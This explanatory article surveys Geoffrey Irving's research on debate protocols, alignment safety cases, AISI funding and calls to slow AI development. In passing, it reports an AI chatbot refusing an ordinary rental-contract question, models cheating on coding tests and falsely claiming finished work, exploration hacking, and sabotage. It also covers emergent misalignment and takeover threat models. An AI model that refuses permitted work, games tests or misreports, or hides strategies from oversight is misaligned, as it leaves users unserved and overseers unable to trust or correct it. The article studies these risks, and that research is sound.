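If all 100 steps must hold, ρ is 100, and the protocol does no better than checking steps at random. The protocol can do much better when an argument rests on many pieces of evidence. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. To overturn the majority, 50 of those 200, or a quarter, have to be wrong, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 if 2,000 of 3,000 studies found that the drug works.

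When Alice has no stable argument, she loses even if she is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe this as erring on the side of safety, since the protocol can't be used to tell true claims from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. Mathematical proofs are an obvious problem, because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof. The paper suggests that debaters could supply machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and use the new protocol for less formal ones.

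In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a June 2025 blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Irving reported that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the truth. They did not know how often real questions meet that condition, or whether a human judge can tell that pieces of evidence are independent. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun later found an error in the paper's main theorem. The original definition of stability used the probability of each subclaim given the others, and the theorem didn't hold under it. The three fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

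### Objections and replies

Beth Barnes, who had run the physics debates, commented on the post that she admired the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title a bit misleading. She had always seen the hard part as accepting honest arguments that look obfuscated, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. Irving said he agreed with her first comment, which had made the general point.

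Barnes saw two remaining hopes. The first was that obfuscated arguments may be rare in practice. In her experiments, the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The second was that someone may find a protocol for determining whether the debaters understand a subject well enough to know roughly where a flaw would be. Mathematicians often have this kind of understanding and can quickly sense that a proposed lemma is false.

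A commenter called Gurkenglas asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes two debaters with the same knowledge and rules of thumb, such as two copies of one model. If Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or context, she shouldn't be able to hide anything from him. He accepted that this fails if Alice is a stronger or very different model. The assumption is easy to satisfy at the start of training, but the two copies learn different roles, so someone would have to check that they stay similar enough.

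Charlie Steiner, another commenter, raised the problem of systematic human bias. If people rate any pleasant-sounding claim as probable, Alice, who writes the subclaims, could phrase them to draw contradictory judgements from the human. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the human or for being inconsistent. Irving answered by separating two questions. The first is whether the result would be safe if people could examine every branch of the argument, which would take enormous effort. The second is whether debate reproduces that result with little effort. Bias can make the answer to the first question no, and even a perfect debate would then reproduce the mistake. He called this "a big issue" and gave automated safety research as an example, because people like to be optimistic that new safety schemes will work. The prover-estimator rules do not include Irving's own partial remedy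 for such errors.

### Tests with language models

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) lists five debate experiments from 2023 and 2024. One is *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Zachary Kenton, Brown-Cohen and others. In this line of work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues see "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard sets of questions.

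Such results provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. In his exchange with Barnes, Irving said that follow-up experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Barnes wanted experiments that use well-trained human judges who engage deeply with each question, and that demand very high reliability. An experiment that only has to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each one has to be cheap and shallow. Jacob Pfau, who has written with Irving on related problems, suggested having debaters argue over whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. Only the debaters would see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could offer a correct proof that the textbook doesn't use, so the honest debater would have to argue from mathematical taste, and it is unclear what would count as independent evidence in that argument.

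In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models on the prover-estimator protocol. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. Both debaters started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has about a billion parameters and is tiny by 2026 standards. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge. Training ran for up to 100 rounds. In each round, the estimator learned to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts, and in every fifth round the prover also trained, using reinforcement learning. This roughly follows the 2025 paper's recommendation to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns against a strong reply.

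Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no upward trend, and the prover's average reward stayed mostly negative. The prover hardly changed from the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters made just as little progress, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator rated almost everything near 50%, even though it could read the passage.

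Guan and Hou conclude that models may not be able to learn a game by standard training even if honesty is its best strategy. That is a real gap in the theory, but their experiment is weak evidence of how large it is. They describe the failures as structural, but also list small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and noisy verdicts among the likely causes. If a prover can't split a question into relevant parts, the experiment can't test the incentives. They also built no cases with hidden flaws, so the experiment doesn't test the protocol's main purpose. In one respect, their setup was easier than the real problem, because the estimator could learn from the judge's verdicts on subclaims. Nobody would have reliable verdicts on the hard questions that debate is meant for.

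Much stronger models would probably produce better subclaims, but Irving doubts that even those models can yet show how debate would go with superintelligence. He told 80,000 Hours that people can exchange dozens or hundreds of points in a debate, far more than the few turns that models manage. This is part of his case for working on theory alongside experiments. But he also said that nobody can yet prove, even in a toy setting, that scalable oversight would work for a model with superintelligent abilities ("currently you absolutely cannot do that").

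In August 2026 Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. The debate took place at ILIAD III, an alignment conference, and *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) is a written record of it. The two began by taking turns stating beliefs they expected the other to reject, and the listener held his hand higher the more he disagreed. When Yudkowsky opened with the claim that aligning superintelligence is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors", Irving raised his hand high. A better debate protocol could settle only part of this disagreement, because Yudkowsky's claim is also about whether institutions can carry out a solution.

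## Safety cases, public research funding and the call to slow AI development

Irving moved from DeepMind to AISI because he thought safety research needed more time and governments could help provide it. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that every technical approach to safety still had major problems that had to be solved before anyone could rely on it, and that researchers had known about many of them for years. He thought most people at AI companies meant well, but that competition pushed them to put speed ahead of caution. Governments could help companies coordinate on safer choices, and few senior researchers were working on that. He had accepted that safety research inside a company also speeds up AI development, but he was uncomfortable with this.

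### Government, companies and independent research

Irving told 80,000 Hours that government gave him three things the companies had not. He could work with national security officials, who hold some of the information needed to understand the risks. He was close to policymakers. Other governments also listened to AISI, since they sometimes listen only to another government. AISI could present its findings alongside those of METR and Apollo, two independent groups that test AI models, and get a better hearing than either group would have alone. In his first days at AISI, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, which came out of a 2024 AI summit in South Korea.

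When Irving left DeepMind, he thought he was giving up technical safety work to advise on policy, because most of the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computing power. In his farewell post from AISI, he called this "a bad take". Some research does require full-scale training or access to the inner workings of the newest models, but he now thinks company researchers too easily treat that research as all that matters. He blames culture and some groupthink for the narrow range of strategies they try. He left AISI for family reasons, not over any disagreement, and planned to keep advising it.

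He also thinks many safety researchers at AI companies should leave for governments or nonprofits. The companies already employ many of them, so one more adds little, and if someone left, colleagues would do some of their work. AISI finds it much easier to hire talented junior people than senior ones. He accepts that it would probably be bad if everyone left at once. Another reason to stay is that company researchers have access to the newest models and can directly change how the next one is trained. His argument is weakest for someone whose work nobody else would continue, though he thinks fewer people are in that position than believe they are.

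### What a safety case is

When Irving was deciding whether to join AISI, most of its technical work was testing models for dangerous abilities. He asked what he would do there if others were already handling that. Someone replied "What do you think?", and he filled a whiteboard with topics, including safety cases, which became his main one.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Tests show what a model did under certain conditions, and the developer has to explain in the safety case why those results justify using the model. The simplest argument is that the model is too weak to do serious harm. As models improve, developers have to argue instead that their safeguards would contain a model that tried to do harm, or that the model would not try. A safety case that argues the model would not try is called an alignment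 safety case.

AISI set up a Safety Case Team soon after Irving arrived and later split it, because different risks needed different work. For example, companies already have defences against people who try to misuse models to make biological weapons, so AISI can try to break those defences. But experts still disagree about whether misaligned AI is a plausible threat.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises this whole line of research for borrowing the term "safety case" from older safety-critical industries without adopting their practice. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly treated it as a justification to write after a model has been built. The criticism applies less to the debate-based sketch that Irving cowrote, because its argument starts from how the developer trains the model.

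### A safety case built on debate

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out the argument a developer could make if several missing pieces of evidence existed. They imagine a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI system as a researcher. One copy discusses ideas with staff but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. Staff send this second copy a question that would take a person one to three working weeks. After perhaps 12 hours, it sends back something like a research paper, and staff then reset the data centre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results.

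Debate training can make bad answers rare but can't rule them out. The argument therefore works only in a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can't do much damage. Buhl and colleagues express this as a limit on how much worse the system does than a perfectly aligned one:

total loss = O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*)

Here ρ is the most damage one decision can do, *k* is the number of decisions between rounds of retraining, *T* is the total number of decisions, and ε′ is the error rate that remains after training. O(…) means "at most some constant times". The first term grows more slowly than *T*, so its average per decision shrinks over time. The second grows in proportion to *T*, so the developer has to keep either the error rate or the possible damage small.

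The safety case rests on four claims:

1. The system has learned to play the debate game well.
2. A system that plays well gives correct answers almost all the time.
3. Its error rate stays low after the company starts using it.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to a disaster.

For the first claim, the developer would need a proof that good players can exist with realistic computing power, and signs that further training no longer helps. It would also have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy that would earn high reward, so that training never reinforces it. A debater might keep a strong counterargument hidden by never using it. One proposed check is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward barely falls, she probably wasn't avoiding better strategies.

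The second claim is hard to establish because nobody can compare the system's answers with the truth. Buhl and colleagues compare them instead with an imaginary procedure, *M*, that writes out every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges about each one. The developer would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers as *M*, and reasons to think *M* is right. Trial debates on mathematics could test the judges, but good judgement there may not carry over to other subjects. *M* is also flawed because judges who see only the ends of branches would miss a word whose meaning shifts from one branch to another. Prover-estimator debate lacks the cross-examination that countered this trick in the physics debates.

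To support the third claim, the company would keep training the system while using it. The company would assess every answer and action through debate, and the finished paper would have to pass several separate debates before anyone relied on it.

For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that every error that slips through is part of a deliberate plan. If the agent takes 10,000 actions per run and 0.1% of them are bad, it takes ten bad actions on average, so the company is safe only if successful sabotage requires many more than that. This calculation fails if copies of the system can coordinate across resets. Statements that are true but slightly misleading could also do harm over a long period without any debate catching them.

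Buhl and colleagues call the lack of any reliable way to rule out exploration hacking "a major gap". They expect good human judgement to be among the hardest things to secure, and they offer no evidence yet that the arguments would be stable. They don't consider the argument strong with current techniques. The third and fourth claims also fail when a few errors could be catastrophic, as is probably true of the most dangerous systems. They hope an early system in a well-guarded setting could do the alignment research needed for later ones.

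### The Alignment Project

The sketch became the basis for the alignment part of AISI's research agenda. In summer 2025 AISI launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers. AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* lists complexity theory, cognitive science, information theory and cryptography, and benchmark design among the fund's priorities at launch. Several of these fields could help fill gaps in the safety case. For example, complexity theorists can work on better debate protocols, and cognitive scientists can study the mistakes that human judges share.

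The fund began with over £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, along with cloud computing credits and advice from AISI's researchers. The fund was large for its field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year.

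By February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the coalition of funders, and AISI put the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Resolution's founders, some of whom had run the project, later gave the figure as £30 million. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The funded projects cover fields such as mathematics, learning theory and economics and are in eight countries, according to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It is too early to judge their results. The government announced a second round at the same time, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. AISI does expect to offer other academic grants.

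### Why Irving wants more theory

AI companies mostly test alignment methods on the models they have. Irving doubts that this evidence will hold for superintelligence, because people can still judge much of what current models do. He thinks the behaviour of models could change suddenly once people can no longer judge it.

Irving's favourite example of unreliable generalisation comes from Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot. His team had trained it mostly on factual questions, and it was fairly good at avoiding racist answers. After they also trained it to write poetry, it still answered factual questions without racism but was "very happy to write incredibly horrible poetry about racism". Tom Reed, the 80,000 Hours interviewer, objected that a much more capable model would surely apply the same rule to both. Irving agreed that generalisation may improve with capability, but said it was still unreliable.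 He had recently asked Anthropic's Claude Fable about his rental contract, and it refused to answer because it mistook the question for something like a cyberattack.

Irving has disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, since they sketched it on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. According to Irving, Amodei thought that if developers trained a model on plenty of good behaviour and then made it larger, that behaviour would generalise. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites a February 2026 interview with Amodei for a related view, that training on a growing range of tasks will improve performance on tasks outside that range. That view concerns ability, however, and a model could become good at new tasks without becoming trustworthy in them.

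Some evidence favours Amodei. Irving himself mentioned an OpenAI paper in which training on good behaviour made a model behave better in other areas too. Bad behaviour can also spread. In experiments on "emergent misalignment", a model that researchers had trained to write insecure code began to praise dictators. Irving thinks models learn from human writing that certain traits go together, so changing one can change the others. This could help alignment if researchers understood how to preserve the good combinations as models improve.

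Irving argues that a mistake in alignment is harder to fix than one in capability. Developers can try again if a training method produces a weak model, but they get no second attempt if it produces a superintelligent system that takes over the world. Researchers can use theory to study that case in advance, by writing down a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent system and checking which training methods would work on it. The simplified model may leave out whatever matters most, so Irving also wants small experiments to test the same problems.

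### Resolution and automated research

Resolution plans to pursue several approaches at once, including scalable oversight, learning theory and the study of model personalities, because its founders don't expect any single one to succeed. One aim is an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that unsafe behaviour becomes rare enough once training time and data are large enough. Such proofs exist for some reinforcement learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution doesn't expect to produce one for them. It hopes to prove guarantees under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training closer to those assumptions, though this would still leave room for doubt about a real system.

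Resolution also expects a lot of help from AI, because computers can check proofs and so theoretical work gives AI systems clearer feedback than most alignment research does. The founders chose not to join an AI company partly because they "might need to yell". If they find mainly obstacles, they want to be free to publicise them. Later in 2026 Resolution announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, with $52 million of it dependent on hiring and the work's computing needs. The grant is about 13 times what the same funder spent on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, though it may cover several years.

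In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Irving, Aleksandr Bowkis and others at AISI warn about plans in which each generation of AI helps assess whether the next is safe. They argue that the final assessment could be convincing but badly wrong, even if none of the systems tries to sabotage the work.

Much alignment research consists of what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success and on which people make systematic mistakes. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small model implies about a superintelligent one. Training AI on human approval favours the errors people miss, and AI may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for. Current models already mislead people about their work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in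 29% of cases.

The evidence can also mislead even when every paper is sound. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. The chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million if they are independent, but 20% if they all rest on one assumption that has a 20% chance of being false. Papers by copies of the same AI system are likely to share assumptions, and reviewers may not know which ones. Bowkis and colleagues write that existing oversight methods, including debate, do not handle this problem well.

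Formal proofs would remove some of these errors, but they wouldn't show that the researchers had chosen the right definitions. Resolution's founders suggest that choosing the right definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. They say they are not confident that automation will work in time. One proposal from Bowkis and colleagues is to have AI systems condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check closely.

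### Timing, risk and a pause

In June 2026 Irving said he thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. Models were already strong at tasks with checkable answers, such as coding and mathematics. He expected companies to extend this to tasks that need judgement by collecting better data, which models were increasingly able to produce themselves. Reed pointed out that if models generalise as poorly as Irving believes, gathering data on every long and messy task might take ten years. Irving replied that it could and that he hoped it would, but he said planning skills from coding and AI research would carry over to some extent.

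In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, a TIME essay published on 3 October 2026, Irving put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, though he wrote that he was "not claiming precision". The number reflects how many basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. It therefore reflects ignorance more than calculation, and someone equally unsure could defend a much lower or higher figure. In 2024 he had told TIME that alignment was solvable but progress was slow.

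Irving argued in the essay that a superintelligent system could kill everyone with four kinds of skill, which *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, lists as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordination between AI agents. Companies train models for very similar abilities. Irving explains why a system would want to kill everyone with an older argument, that power and resources are useful for almost any long-term plan. Models already cheat in small ways despite their developers' efforts, and he sees no strong reason why a slightly misaligned model would start behaving well once it could do something much worse.

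Rohin Shah, a former DeepMind colleague of Irving's, has argued that companies will train models on tasks lasting a week or a month, which is too short for a model to gain anything by taking over the world, so models won't learn to do it. Irving thinks this is completely wrong, because a plan that takes years can consist of steps that each take less than a week. His reply shows that models might be able to carry out such a plan, but not that training would give them a motive to.

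Another critic, the science writer Philip Ball, questions the whole subject. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has imposed the story that AI could destroy humanity. Companies may benefit from making their products sound powerful, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and Irving is asking them to stop. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, wrote that he didn't know how worried he ought to be. Until recently, climate change had worried him more. He still agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are so high.

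Christiano, Irving's coauthor on debate, is also worried but wants a more conditional pause. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a November podcast interview, he gave a one-in-three chance that AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if development doesn't slow. He wants companies to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He doesn't think any single current alignment approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

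Irving thinks AI development should already have slowed down, and that it should do so now. He would like governments to work on defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases, arrange pauses of at least a few months before companies train especially dangerous models, and seek an international treaty with inspections. Even a short pause could help, because safe training methods may be two to ten times slower than the others, and a company in a close race would fall behind if it used them. He believes agreement among fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could be enough.

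Reed said it would be hard to check that Chinese companies were slowing down as much as American ones. Irving said the effects would never be exactly equal and that countries would have to accept this. On the economic cost, he argued that businesses have barely begun to use what current models can do, so growth would continue for years without new ones. He conceded that a pause would delay the benefits of stronger models. He doesn't think a pause would stop progress altogether, and expects superintelligence before long even with a slowdown.
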